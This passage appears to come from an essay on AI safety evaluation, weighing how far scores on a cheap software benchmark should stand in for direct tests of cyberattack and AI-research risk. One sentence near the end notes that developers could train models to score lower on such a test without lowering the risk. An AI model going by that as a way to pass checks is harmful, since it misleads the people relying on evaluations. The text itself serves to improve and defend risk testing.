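These checks require direct tests, but the scores also inform the decisions. Other warning signs require less testing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates the reliability of each predicted benchmark score from features of the model and the benchmark, and from how much different prediction methods disagree. When Huang and colleagues sorted models by their results on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, three stood out from the rest. Those three also behaved so differently on another benchmark that past scores gave little useful guidance. An evaluator who sees such a warning should reduce the assumed correlations before choosing more tests.

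### A minimum of direct tests

An evaluator can require some direct tests for the most serious risks, regardless of those tests' knowledge gradients. Suppose a developer runs the cyberattack test first instead of the software test. This loses 0.047 units if the assumed correlations are right, but gains 0.380 units if software work is unrelated to the other risks. If these are the only two possibilities, the developer should run the direct test first unless they are more than 89 percent sure that the correlations of 0.8 are right. If there is enough time for two tests, the requirement changes nothing, because the cyberattack and AI research tests were already the best pair.

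One direct test may not be enough to undo a mistake. If a software score has wrongly shifted the cyberattack estimate, one cyberattack test removes on average only 40 percent of the shift, because the evaluator gives the old estimate more weight than the new score. Four tests remove 73 percent. The minimum number of direct tests should therefore depend on how noisy the test is. A fixed rule of one test per risk would give too little protection when tests are short or there are few tasks.

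Smola suggests making some benchmarks mandatory before choosing the rest, and running the full set periodically. This is meant to stop developers from optimising their models for a few benchmarks, but it would also keep the correlations up to date. Full evaluations are expensive, so a developer might reserve them for large jumps in capability or changes in training, when old correlations are most likely to fail.

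A stricter rule would let indirect evidence add safeguards but never remove them. In the example, this rule would avoid the loss of 0.043 units on the cyberattack decision if the correlation were zero, but give up a gain of 0.179 units if it were 0.8. A developer who believes that the estimated benefits already reflect the severity of each risk would rarely have reason to adopt the rule. The rule makes more sense when removing a safeguard is hard to reverse, or when the developer suspects that the estimates leave out the worst outcomes.

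### When indirect evidence is all there is

The case for relying on spillover is much stronger when no direct test is available in time. This is always true for large-scale misuse, and it can be true for a risk whose only direct test is a months-long study with human experts. Without the software test, the evaluator would then have to decide on the prior alone, so the break-even correlation is 0.20 instead of 0.71. Even an evaluator who updates as if the correlation were certainly 0.8 benefits on average if there is at least a 26 percent chance that it is 0.8 rather than zero.

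Independence is also an assumption, and when it is wrong it can lead evaluators to underestimate a risk. For example, a new model might be 2 units above the prior mean on all three risks. A software score that reflects this raises the cyberattack estimate by 0.8 under correlated beliefs but leaves it unchanged under independent beliefs.

A wrong correlation matrix can distort many decisions at once, and running more indirect tests does not average out the error. The evidence on stronger models suggests that the matrix is most likely to be wrong for the most capable new models, whose risks are also the hardest to judge from experience. If a cheap coding test determines which safeguards developers need, they have an incentive to make the error worse by training models to score lower on it without lowering the risk.

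A developer should therefore trust spillover less when a mistake would be harder to correct. If a cyberattack study will finish in two months, a high software score can justify temporary safeguards now, and the developer can use the study's results to decide whether to keep them. If the developer is about to release a model's weights, which nobody can recall, a low software score is a poor reason to go ahead without waiting for the study.
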